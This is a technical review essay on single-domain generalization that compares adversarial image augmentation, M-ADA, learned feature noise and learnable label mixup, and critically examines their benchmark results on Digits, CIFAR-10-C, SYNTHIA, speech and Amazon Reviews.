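# Learned feature noise, label mixing and random augmentation for single-domain generalization: can synthesized domains cover real distribution shifts?

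## One training domain, unknown test domains

Single-domain generalization means training a model on data from one source, such as one hospital, camera or drawing style, so that it also works on data from many other sources not used in training. This is difficult even for tasks that look easy. Qiao and Peng (2021), in *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains*, trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on a plain background, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The classifier got 27.8% of the SVHN digits right, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

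The training used ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the training data. ERM works well when the test data come from the same distribution, but images of house numbers come from a different distribution than MNIST. They have colours, printed fonts and blur, and often include parts of neighbouring digits.

Qiao and Peng's motivating example is medical diagnosis. Images differ considerably between hospitals, and a diagnostic system may have to handle a new hospital's images when nobody has the time or resources to update the model. Gathering data from several hospitals beforehand would help, but Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) point out in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* that budgets and privacy can rule that out.

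### Domains, and what training may use

A domain is a data distribution with its own conditions of collection, such as one scanner or one city. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, write it as a pair of p(x), the probability of each input x, and p(y|x), the probability of each label y given that input. The model trains on the source domain and is tested on target domains it has not seen before. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) specifies that the target distribution differs from the source and stays inaccessible throughout training, so nobody can use target data to align, calibrate or adapt the model.

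Most methods address this by creating synthetic domains, called augmented domains, by altering the source data or the network's internal features during training. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) includes this remedy in its definition of the problem, which it says a model should solve "through generating images in diverse domain styles". It seems better to leave the remedy out of the definition, since researchers disagree about whether generated domains help on real targets.

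Domain adaptation is easier than single-domain generalization because training can use target data. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained one network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. An extra branch classifies each image by domain, and training adjusts the shared features so that this branch fails, which makes the features similar across the two domains. The method failed on MNIST to SVHN even though it trained on target images, and Ganin and Lempitsky knew of no unsupervised method that succeeded. The reverse direction was much easier, and a network trained on SVHN alone got 59% on MNIST. They attributed the difference to SVHN being more diverse. So the variety within the source matters, as well as its distance from the target.

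In multi-source generalization, a model trains on several labelled source domains but sees no target data. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), for example, trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tests on sketches. Several sources can be compared, and if a feature identifies horses in both photographs and cartoons, there is some reason to expect it to work in sketches. A single source allows no such comparison and leaves only what *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) calls "intra-domain cues". *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) considers single-source generalization harder for the same reason.

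### Inside the classifier

Methods differ in which part of the network they alter. The digit classifier takes a 32-by-32-pixel image. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. The version that Peng, Qiao and Zhao describe has 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 128 in its second. Later layers turn the feature maps into an embedding, a single list of 1,024 numbers, and the last layer turns the embedding into ten probabilities, one for each digit. A feature perturbation is a change to these intermediate values, such as adding noise to the feature maps while leaving the pixels unchanged.

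The label has a numerical form too. A one-hot label for ten digits is a list of ten numbers, all zero except for a one in the position of the right digit. Training compares it with the network's probabilities through the cross-entropy loss

−Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

where yᵢ is the label's entry for class i and ŷᵢ is the network's probability for that class. With a one-hot label every term but one vanishes, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true digit: about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. A one-hot label leaves no room for doubt. Mixup, which averages pairs of examples together with their labels, and label smoothing, which moves a little probability to the other classes, both soften it.

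### The test sets

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified, from synthetic shifts, where somebody has modified existing images to test robustness. Because "synthetic" also describes augmented training data, "constructed shift" is a clearer name for the second kind. A constructed shift is defined exactly by the operation used to modify the images, whereas a natural shift arises because the data come from another place, time or equipment, and nobody has a full list of what changed.

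**Digits** combines both kinds. It has five collections, normally with MNIST as the source and the other four as targets. USPS (handwritten digits from postal codes) and SVHN are natural. SVHN holds over 600,000 digits from Google Street View, according to its Hugging Face dataset card. MNIST-M is constructed. Ganin and Lempitsky made it by laying MNIST digits over patches of colour photographs and taking the absolute difference at each pixel. They also made SYN, half a million images rendered from Windows fonts, and chose the backgrounds, positions and blur by hand to imitate SVHN. An average over the four targets therefore combines results on street photographs, two artificial sets and USPS, which is so close to MNIST that the classifier from the opening example scores 76.5% on it.

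**CIFAR-10-C** applies 19 synthetic corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) established this style of test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, choosing common kinds of damage over worst-case damage aimed at a particular network. Averages can differ between papers because Qiao and Peng test on 15 of the corruptions, while Peng, Qiao and Zhao test on all 19.

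**PACS** has 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Li and colleagues assembled it from existing photograph and sketch collections and from Google Images. **DomainNet** is larger, with about 0.6 million images in 345 classes and six domains (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings from an online game, photographs and sketches). Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, found most of the images by searching the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting", and 20 annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing the bad ones. The shifts in both datasets are natural, meaning that nobody altered the images to create them. But the shift from photograph to sketch is very different from the shift between two hospital scanners, so a result on one is weak evidence by itself about the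 other.

The remaining two concern street scenes, and the task is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either occupies, for each class, and averages the results. *The SYNTHIA Dataset* (Ros et al., 2016) describes the virtual world used to generate the labelled city images in **SYNTHIA**. In the protocol that Qiao and Peng follow, a model trains on 900 images of a highway under one condition, such as dawn, and is tested on a New York-like city and an old European town at dawn, in fog, at night, in spring and in winter. A designer sets the town and the weather in software, so the shift is best counted as constructed, though it is far richer than blur. For **GTAV**, the source domain comes from *Playing for Data* (2016),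 which describes pixel-level labels for 25 thousand images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The model trains on game images and is tested on photographs of real streets, so this shift is natural on the target side.

### Kinds of shift

Appearance shift changes how an image looks but not what it means. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines common corruptions this way, and changes of colour, texture, lighting and sensor are also appearance shifts. Much of the case for perturbing features rests on this kind of shift. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe the intuition behind such methods as being that domains often differ in style while the content stays the same.

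Many shifts are of other kinds. Geometry changes when objects are rotated, rescaled or differently proportioned, as when a cartoon dog has a much larger head than a photographed one. Content changes when images contain different things, such as clutter around a house number or a type of vehicle absent from the highway. Class frequencies, p(y), change between a screening programme and a specialist clinic, because a larger share of the clinic's patients are ill. The input-label relation, p(y|x), changes if radiologists at a second hospital call a shadow a nodule at a smaller size than radiologists at the first, so the same scan can have a different correct label at each hospital.

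Real shifts often combine these kinds. Between MNIST and SVHN, the appearance, geometry and content all change, and probably the class frequencies as well, since house numbers start with 1 more often than with 9. Some kinds are also easier to synthesize than others. Altering colours takes a line of code, but a type of vehicle that never appears in the source images has to come from another source. Altering an image while keeping its label also assumes that p(y|x) stays the same, so a model can't learn the second hospital's threshold from any amount of such data. Khoee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for standard domain generalization, in which all domains share the same labels.

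### Two senses of coverage

Researchers often want augmented domains to "cover" the targets, which can mean two things, and one can hold without the other. *Support coverage* means that the target inputs fall within the support of the synthesized training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. *Functional coverage* means that a model trained on the synthesized data makes few errors on the target, whether or not the two look alike.

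Engineers who train a robot's controller in simulation try to achieve support coverage. They first build a simulator close to the real machine and calibrate it, then randomize its settings. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains the calibration as a way to ensure that the randomized simulators "can cover the real-world variability". For instance, if the simulated friction ranges from low to high, the real robot's friction should lie somewhere in between.

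In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a detector to locate objects using only simulated images with random, non-realistic textures, and no pre-training on real images. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 cm. Real photographs do not resemble the training images, so at the level of pixels the detector achieved functional coverage without support coverage.

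Support coverage may still hold inside the network, where real photographs could land among the simulated ones even though their pixels differ. Tobin and colleagues suggest that with enough variability the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation". A claim of support coverage therefore has to name the space in which it holds. Peng, Qiao and Zhao make theirs in the embedding. They plot the source and augmented domains in two dimensions, find that their method spreads the augmented domains over a larger region, and take this as better overlap with the unseen domains. But the same training produced the embedding, and reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, so error rates on the target are better evidence.

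Gaussian noise on every pixel can in principle produce any image, so literal support coverage is trivial to achieve. To be useful, training must produce target-like inputs often enough to affect what the model learns. Support coverage also doesn't guarantee functional coverage. Even if every scan from the second hospital fell within the training range, the model would still mislabel some of them if that hospital used a different threshold for a nodule.

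Hofmeijer and colleagues describe diversifying the training data as a way to expand its support, but add that unseen domains may still fall outside it. The 1.5 cm detector suggests that a model can still work when they do. Researchers disagree about how to get functional coverage from a single source. Qiao and Peng favor learning the noise added to the features, by searching for changes that raise the model's loss, and mixing the labels to match, with an uncertainty estimate as the guide. A rival view, closer to that of Tobin and colleagues, is that random alterations are sufficient if they are broad enough, even if they ignore the model's errors. Sceptics of both approaches hold that one source does not contain the shifts that matter, so reworking it cannot replace data from elsewhere.

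## The case for learned feature noise

The argument for learning the noise is that a network fails under particular changes to its input, and random noise rarely produces one of them. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. At any point in training, changing those numbers in one particular direction raises the network's loss fastest, and a random step typically has only about 1/55 of its length along that direction. Random pixel noise therefore has to be much larger than a well-aimed change to do the same damage. Finding the direction takes little extra computation, because the calculation that trains the network can give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as well as the weights.

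This arithmetic is a stronger argument against pixel noise than against random colours or textures, which change thousands of pixels together, often in ways that real images vary too. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) argues instead that the random renderings of Tobin and colleagues need a simulator, whereas a search for damaging changes can start from any dataset. With such a search, the designer also doesn't have to guess which variations will matter.

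### The worst-case objective

Volpi and colleagues write the goal as

minimize over θ: sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; (X, Y))] : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ for the loss, P₀ for the source distribution and D for a distance between distributions. The supremum (sup) is the highest average loss the current network could have on any distribution P within distance ρ of the source, and training looks for weights that make this worst loss as small as possible. An exact solution would guarantee that no domain within ρ has a higher average loss than the value reached. But the guarantee doesn't cover domains farther away than ρ, and nobody knows in advance how far a new hospital is from the source. Volpi and colleagues call this a key difficulty in applying the formulation.

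The choice of D decides which domains count as near. They use a Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from point to point, because it allows P to contain images that the source never produces. They measure the cost in the embedding. Moving an example with embedding z and label y to one with embedding z′ and label y′ costs

½‖z − z′‖² if y = y′, and infinity otherwise.

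Colouring a grey digit changes most of its pixels, but the coloured digit still counts as close if the embedding hardly moves. The infinite cost is meant to preserve labels, but it also puts any domain with different class frequencies infinitely far from the source, because some probability would have to move between labels. No value of ρ therefore includes a specialist clinic with a larger share of ill patients than the source. Taken literally, the guarantee doesn't cover SVHN either if its digits occur in different proportions from MNIST's.

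Nobody can search over all distributions directly, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a price γ per unit of distance. The search then splits into a separate problem for each training image x₀ with label y₀, which is to find the image x that maximizes

ℓ(θ; (x, y₀)) − γ · (cost of moving from x₀ to x).

A large penalty weight γ corresponds to a small ρ. If the loss rises by 3 for every unit the embedding moves, the best move with γ = 1 is 3 units, which adds 9 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 4.5. With γ = 10, the best move is only 0.3 units.

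The procedure alternates between training the network and generating new images. For the digits, the network trains for 100 steps. The program then copies a sample of the training images, changes each copy's pixels in 15 small steps that raise the objective above, and adds the results to the training set with their original labels. After one or more rounds, the network trains on everything collected so far. Adversarial training against attacks is similar, but its changes are meant to be imperceptible, whereas these can be large as long as the embedding stays close to the original image's.

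Volpi and colleagues also show that when γ is large, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around each training embedding. Training therefore flattens the loss near the source examples. This could plausibly give functional coverage without support coverage, because a target image that looks nothing like the altered ones may still fall in a region where the network's prediction is stable.

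In the digit experiments, the method beat ERM on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN at every γ tested, and measuring distance in the embedding worked better than measuring it in pixels. Accuracy fell on USPS, which the paper attributes to its closeness to MNIST, because a search for the worst case does not explore the area around the source. Since ρ is unknown, the paper's workaround is to train seven networks with γ from 1 down to 0.000001 and use the most confident network for each test image. This rule seems fragile, since a network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar images, but the ensemble did score higher than the single models.

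The method also helped on SYNTHIA, most reliably when the source was a night scene, where it always beat ERM by a statistically significant margin. Volpi and colleagues think a model trained only on night scenes becomes strongly biased towards dark scenery, and that the worst-case examples counteract this.

The objective doesn't specify what kind of change to search over. *AdvST* (2023) applies it to distributions made by semantic image transformations, within a distance limit that rules out changing a sample's label. The case for searching therefore doesn't by itself show that noise is the right thing to search over.

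### M-ADA and the push away from the source

The penalty that keeps the altered images recognizable also keeps them close to the source. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, saw this as the main limit of the earlier method. Their own, M-ADA (Meta-Learning based Adversarial Domain Augmentation), changes each image so as to increase

L_task − α L_const + β L_relax

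L_task is the classification loss and L_const is the embedding cost from before. The new term, L_relax, comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. For digits, the code has 20 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the image. An autoencoder trained only on MNIST rebuilds MNIST-like images well and other images badly. It rebuilds the altered image x⁺ as V(x⁺), and the error ‖x⁺ − V(x⁺)‖² indicates how far x⁺ has moved from the source. Increasing this error moves the image away from the source in pixels, while L_const keeps its embedding close, so the ideal augmented domain looks unlike MNIST but has almost the same embeddings.

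The push increased the Wasserstein distance between the source and augmented domains from 0.032 to 0.078. Average accuracy on the four digit targets was 59.5% for the full method, 55.4% without the push and 58.7% without the pull. The push therefore added about four points, and the pull added less than one. Since the pull is the term that provides the theory's worst-case guarantee, its small contribution suggests that accuracy has little to do with staying inside a certified region.

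It is also unclear whether anything stops an altered 3 from turning into an 8. The formula sets an infinite penalty on a changed label, but Peng and colleagues, in their extended account of the method, assume that the label never changes if the steps are small enough. Adding domains seems to help only up to a point. Accuracy peaked with three augmented domains and fell as more were added, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to too many adversarial samples making training unstable.

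On CIFAR-10-C, M-ADA's advantage over ERM grew with the severity of the corruption, from 2.7 points at the mildest level to 9.5 at the most severe (65.6% against 56.1%). M-ADA also needs only one network at test time, with 4.5 million parameters against 31.9 million for Volpi and colleagues' ensemble. However, it requires pre-training an autoencoder, as Khoee and colleagues note, and the algorithm retrains the autoencoder on each new augmented domain.

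### Noise on the features

Qiao and Peng kept the adversarial search but dropped the autoencoder and altered features instead of pixels. They chose features partly because every neural network has intermediate features, including networks for text and speech, where a rule for altering pixels is no use. They also wanted a distribution of changes for each input, rather than the single altered copy that earlier methods produced, so that they could use its spread as a measure of uncertainty.

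A small auxiliary network runs beside the main one. For every feature value h that it perturbs, it outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ. The program draws a number e from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread, and replaces the feature with

h⁺ = h + Softplus(e), where Softplus(e) = ln(1 + exp(e)).

Suppose h = 2.0, μ = −1 and σ = 0.5. The noise e is μ plus σ times a draw from the standard normal distribution. If that draw is 1, then e = −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Softplus(−0.5) is about 0.47, so the new feature is 2.0 + 0.47 = 2.47. With σ = 2, the same draw gives e = 1 and a feature of about 3.31. A standard draw of −1 gives a feature of about 2.20 with the smaller σ and 2.05 with the larger one. Raising σ widens the range mostly upwards, so it increases the average size of the change as well as its spread.

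Softplus is always positive, so the noise can never lower a feature at the layer where it enters. Even e = 0 raises the feature by ln 2, or about 0.69, and only a strongly negative e leaves it nearly unchanged (at e = −5 the shift is below 0.01). Qiao and Peng say they apply Softplus to stabilize training and do not discuss the fact that it prevents the noise from lowering features. This restriction may not matter much, because later layers have negative weights too and raising all the other features has some of the same effect as lowering one. But fog and blur weaken the response of filters that detect edges, and the noise cannot imitate that directly.

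Lee, Nam and colleagues (2019) used a close predecessor of this formula in *Meta Dropout*. They also passed Gaussian noise through Softplus, but they multiplied the features by the result. The multiplier could be below or above 1, so the noise could weaken a feature as well as strengthen it. They also had a better training signal, because their network learned from many small classification tasks, each with its own test examples, and they could adjust the noise to lower the error on real held-out data. With a single source domain there is no held-out domain, so the adversarial objective has to substitute for it. Lee and colleagues fixed the Gaussian's variance at 1 after finding that a learned variance did not improve generalization, whereas Qiao and Peng learn σ and base their uncertainty estimate on it.

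The auxiliary network learns its noise by maximizing

L(θ; S⁺) − β‖z − z⁺‖²

where S⁺ is the augmented domain, L is the main network's loss on it, and z and z⁺ are the embeddings before and after the noise. As an illustration, take a digit that the network classifies correctly with 90% probability, for a loss of 0.1. Suppose one pattern of noise cuts this to 10%, for a loss of 2.3, and moves the embedding by a squared distance of 1. With β = 1 it scores 2.3 − 1 = 1.3. A second pattern that does the same damage but moves the embedding by a squared distance of 4 scores −1.7, so the auxiliary network prefers the first. With β = 10 the first pattern scores −7.7 and almost no noise at all would be better. Qiao and Peng did find that digit accuracy dropped sharply at β = 10, and they give the same explanation, that a large β keeps the augmented domains too similar to the source.

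Where the noise is added also matters. For digits, they add it after both convolutional layers. For CIFAR-10, they add it only after the first, because noise in the next few layers or blocks severely degraded performance. They attribute this to the noise's large effect on the embedding. Early features mostly describe edges and colours, which suggests that the method works best on shifts in appearance.

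Qiao and Peng plot the noise for MNIST and find that most of it is in the background and leaves the digit readable. This suggests that the labels stay correct, but MNIST is a favourable case because its empty background carries no information about the class. In a street scene, the network has to label the objects in the background too.

### The training loop

Each round of training has three steps adapted from meta-learning, which trains a model on one task so that it does well on another.

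1. *Meta-train.* The main network takes a trial step on the source data, which gives temporary weights θ* = θ − α∇L(θ; S), where S is the source domain and α the step size.
2. *Meta-test.* The auxiliary network generates K noisy versions of the features, together with softened labels based on the same μ and σ, and the program measures the loss of the temporary weights θ* on them.
3. *Meta-update.* The program goes back to the original weights θ and changes both them and the auxiliary network so as to reduce the loss from the second step.

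The loop favors weights from which a step that helps on the source also helps on the augmented domains, whereas training on a plain mixture of source and noisy data only favors weights that fit both. To a first approximation, the meta-test loss equals the loss on the augmented data minus α times the dot product of the source and augmented gradients. Minimizing it therefore favors features for which the two gradients align. If a step improves the source by exploiting MNIST's black background, and the noise has disturbed that background, the gradients don't align and the loop discourages the step. M-ADA uses almost the same loop, which improved its result on digits by 0.9 points.

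The meta-update minimizes a variational objective:

(1/K) Σₖ −log p(yₖ⁺ | x, hₖ⁺; θ*) + KL[ q(h⁺ | x; θ*, ψ) ‖ p(h⁺ | x; θ*, ψ) ]

The first part is the cross-entropy loss averaged over K draws of the noise. If the network assigns the true class probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% under three draws, the losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.07. A single draw could give any of these losses, so using more draws makes the estimate less variable. Digit accuracy rose gradually from K = 1 to K = 15 and then levelled off.

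The second part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here q is the distribution of noisy features that the auxiliary network (with weights ψ) produces, and it should approximate the true distribution p, which nobody can compute. Variational methods usually replace p with a standard Gaussian, which pulls the noise towards mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Qiao and Peng reject this because it could restrict how uncertain the augmented domains become. They let the adversarial objective shape q instead, and give no separate formula for p. The adversarial search therefore seems to replace the second term in practice, which makes the Bayesian interpretation of the objective looser than the notation suggests.

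The adversarial objective trains the auxiliary network to raise the main network's loss, while the meta-update trains it to lower that loss. Qiao and Peng suggest that without this second objective the perturbations might accumulate too much. They report that the augmented domains move gradually further from the source during training, so that the main network trains on easy domains before hard ones.

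After training, the main network classifies new images on its own, and the auxiliary network only estimates uncertainty. Peng and colleagues report that, on digits, their method uses about 25% fewer parameters than M-ADA and takes about 30% less time to train (16.4 minutes against 23.7).

### The results in 2021

Peng and colleagues give the digit scores to two decimals, as percentages of correct answers.

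| Target | Kind of target | ERM | Adversarial images (2018) | M-ADA (2020) | Learned feature noise (2021) | Change from M-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | natural | 27.83 | 35.51 | 42.55 | 43.32 | +0.77 |
| MNIST-M | constructed | 52.72 | 60.41 | 67.94 | 67.38 | −0.56 |
| SYN | rendered from fonts | 39.65 | 45.32 | 48.95 | 57.14 | +8.19 |
| USPS | natural | 76.94 | 77.26 | 78.53 | 77.39 | −1.14 |
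| Average | | 49.29 | 54.62 | 59.49 | 61.31 | +1.82 |

The main result in 2021 was an average accuracy of 61.3%, compared with 59.5% for M-ADA. All of that gain comes from SYN. On the other three targets, the learned noise averages 62.7% and M-ADA 63.0%, a difference smaller than the 0.7-point standard deviation that Qiao and Peng report for their overall average. Accuracy rose slightly on SVHN and fell on MNIST-M and USPS.

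Ganin and Lempitsky built SYN to imitate SVHN, but they say the two are still rather distinct, and that the biggest difference is the structured clutter behind the digits in SVHN. The gain of eight points on SYN and less than one on SVHN would make sense if the noise helped with fonts, colours and blur but not with clutter. This is only a guess from one pair of datasets, but it fits the earlier point that content is harder to synthesize than appearance.

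Learned feature noise raised accuracy on SVHN, a natural shift, from 27.8% with ERM to 43.3% without using any target images, though M-ADA had already achieved most of that gain. On USPS, the near target, it gained half a point over ERM, while d-SNE reached 93.2%. That method synthesizes no domains and only pulls examples of the same class together and pushes classes apart. On the other three targets, d-SNE did worse than ERM.

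A few real examples help a lot by comparison. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned M-ADA on 70 labelled SVHN digits, seven per class, and its accuracy on SVHN rose from 36.6% to 56.3%. The 2021 method reached 58.1% with the same 70 images.

Another problem is that Qiao and Peng chose K = 15 and β = 1 by average accuracy on the four target sets, which would not be available in true single-domain generalization. The choice of K probably matters little, but accuracy was sensitive to β, so the digit scores are likely somewhat too high. Volpi and colleagues were more careful, saying that γ could not be properly cross-validated and showing results across its whole range.

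On CIFAR-10-C the improvement was larger and more consistent. Accuracy was 79.6% with one network design, against 75.9% for M-ADA and 69.2% for ERM, and 83.4% with another, against 80.2% and 73.1%. At the highest severity, accuracy was about 20 points higher than ERM's on the noise corruptions and slightly lower on brightness and contrast. One might expect a method that trains on noisy features to do especially well on noisy images, so the average is weaker evidence about shifts that don't resemble noise.

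For speech, Qiao and Peng used Google Commands, a collection of 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 words. They trained on clean recordings and tested on recordings they had altered in five ways, such as by changing the pitch or adding background noise. On all five, the learned noise beat ERM by 1.5 to 2.1 points and M-ADA by 0.4 to 1.6. The shifts are constructed and the gains are modest, but the results support the claim that the method carries over to other kinds of data without special knowledge of them.

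On SYNTHIA, learned noise raised the average scores, but they remained low. With a highway at dawn as the source, average mIoU over the ten target conditions was 18.7 for ERM, 22.3 for M-ADA and 23.5 for the learned noise. With fog as the source, the averages were 27.2, 29.0 and 30.4. Scores varied widely between targets. The learned-noise model trained on the highway at dawn scored 54.9 in the old European town at dawn, but in the New York-like city it scored 7.6 in fog and 2.8 at night. These are large relative improvements over ERM, which scored 2.7 and 0.9 there, but a model that scores 2.8 gets almost nothing in the scene right. M-ADA did better at night, with 4.8. Qiao and colleagues had attributed the small gains on SYNTHIA partly to the limited number of training images.

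The text experiment tests a natural shift between product categories. Amazon Reviews covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and the model is trained on one category and tested on another to classify reviews as positive or negative. Over the twelve pairs of source and target, the learned noise beat ERM by an average of 1.5 points. The largest gain was 3.5 points, from books to electronics. It scored below ERM on two pairs, from DVDs to electronics (75.0% against 75.2%) and from electronics to DVDs (74.5% against 74.8%).

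Qiao and Peng suggest that DVDs and electronics may have similar distributions, so noise designed to create a large shift does harm. Volpi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for USPS, and it makes sense that preparing for distant targets would reduce accuracy on nearby ones. But the rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. If DVDs and electronics were unusually similar, ERM should transfer well between them, yet the model trained on DVDs does worst on electronics. Electronics and kitchen appliances look more similar, with ERM scores of 83.9% and 81.2% in the two directions, and the noise raised both scores by about two points. Some categories may be harder to classify than others, which would make ERM scores a less reliable measure of similarity. Losses of 0.2 and 0.3 points could also be due to chance.

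## The case for mixing labels as well as features

Heavy noise on a digit's features makes the digit harder to identify, but with a one-hot label, the loss is still lowest when the network assigns the labeled digit a probability of 1. Qiao and Peng argue that uncertainty about the features should carry over to the labels, so they soften the labels of altered examples. They start from mixup, which they describe as an exception among earlier augmentation methods because it changes labels as well as inputs.

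### Mixup and manifold mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train a network on weighted averages of two random training examples and of their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, mixing images of a 3 and an 8 gives a strong 3 with a faint 8 over it, and the label is 70% "3" and 30% "8". The program draws λ from Beta(α, α), a distribution between 0 and 1. If α = 1, every value is equally likely. If α is small, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so one example dominates the mixture, and as α approaches 0, mixup becomes ERM. Training on these mixtures is meant to make the network's predictions change gradually between training examples and less erratically outside them.

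On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, mixup lowered one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts separately, each with two strengths of weight decay. The lower of the two errors was 5.18% for ERM, 5.17% for mixed images labeled with the dominant example's class, 5.02% for label smoothing alone, 4.98% for mixed images with smoothed labels, and 4.24% for full mixup. Most of the benefit therefore came from including the second class in the label in the same proportion as in the image.

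Manifold mixup (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) averages examples inside the network. For each batch of images, it picks a layer at random, runs two sets of examples up to that layer, averages their features and labels with the same λ, and runs the result through the remaining layers. A similar network had a CIFAR-10 error of 4.83% without mixing, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup. Verma and colleagues attribute the improvement to flattening, in which the features of each class vary in fewer directions and leave broad regions of low confidence between the classes. On a two-dimensional toy problem, neither dropout nor Gaussian noise on the inputs had the same effect.

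### Does mixup stay inside the source domain?

Qiao and Peng object that linear interpolation can only create examples within the source domain. Each pixel value in a mixed image lies between the corresponding values in two source images, so no mixture of MNIST digits has colour or a cluttered background. They also object that mixup draws λ from a fixed distribution, which limits how flexibly it can combine domains.

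Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, describe mixup in almost the opposite way. They call the set of valid examples the data manifold and argue that mixup works by constraining the network outside it. The two descriptions are compatible, because two overlaid digits usually don't form a valid digit but don't look like a house number either.

The digit scores support Qiao and Peng's objection. Plain mixup averaged 50.1% on the four targets, less than a point above ERM, and its gain on SVHN was just as small. But on CIFAR-10-C it beat ERM by 6.2 and 4.6 points with the two network designs, and came within 0.5 and 2.5 points of M-ADA. Averages of clean photographs don't contain camera noise or compression damage, so mixup seems to have provided functional coverage without support coverage. Staying inside the source domain seems to be a serious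 limitation for digits but a much smaller one for corruptions.

### Learnable label mixup

Qiao and Peng's version averages the clean and noisy features of the same example. A second small network takes the mean μ and spread σ of the noise in the first layer and outputs three numbers, a, b and τ. The program draws λ from Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b), and computes

h_mix = λh + (1 − λ)h⁺ and y_mix = λy + (1 − λ)ỹ

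Here h and h⁺ are the clean and noisy features, and y is the one-hot label. With probability τ, ỹ is a smoothed version of y that gives the true class a probability of ρ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Otherwise ỹ equals y.

Suppose there are ten classes, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.6, and the program smooths the label. The smoothed label gives 0.9 to the true class and 0.1/9, or about 0.0111, to each of the others. The mixed label gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 to the true class and 0.4 × 0.0111, or about 0.0044, to each of the others. If the noise raised a feature from 2.0 to 2.47, the mixed feature is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 2.47, or about 2.19.

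Because the noisy feature is h + Softplus(e), the two formulas simplify to

h_mix = h + (1 − λ) Softplus(e)

y_mix for the true class = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − ρ)

The factor (1 − λ) appears in both the feature and label formulas, so an example that keeps more of its noise also gets a softer label. This improves on ordinary label smoothing, which Zhang and colleagues criticize for ignoring the feature values. But the label formula never mixes in a second class, so the label mixing amounts to label smoothing of varying strength. If the noise makes a 3 look like an 8, "8" still has the same label weight as "1", 0.0044. The true class's weight also never falls below ρ, however large the noise. Because λ lies between 0 and 1, feature mixing can only shrink the noise and can't reach domains beyond those the full noise produces.

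The softer label discourages extreme confidence. With the label above, a network that gives the true class 96% and divides the rest equally has a loss of 0.26, the lowest possible. If it gives the true class 99.99% instead, the loss rises to 0.46, whereas with a one-hot label it would be almost zero.

Only the meta-update trains the mixing network, and it could easily lower the loss by pushing λ towards 1, which would bring back clean features and one-hot labels. The formulas don't show what prevents this. Qiao and Peng's plots for MNIST show more label smoothing when the uncertainty is learned, so the mixing apparently doesn't disappear.

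### How much the mixing adds

Qiao and Peng compared the full method with two variants, one without label augmentation and one that drew λ from Beta(1, 1), so that every value was equally likely. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

| Version | Digits, average of four targets | CIFAR-10-C, highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 60.6 ± 0.76 | 67.4 ± 0.64 |
| Random mixing | 60.9 ± 1.10 | 69.4 ± 0.58 |
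| Learned mixing | 61.3 ± 0.73 | 70.2 ± 0.62 |

On the digits, all three ranges overlap, so the results don't show that mixing helps. On CIFAR-10-C, random mixing adds two points, well outside the error bars, and learning the distribution adds another 0.8, with overlapping ranges. The learned version is ahead on both benchmarks, so it may be slightly better, but most of the measurable gain comes from mixing itself, even when it is random. That gain is small compared with the contribution of the adversarial search, since removing the search lowers accuracy by 9.5 points on the digits and 10.2 on CIFAR-10-C.

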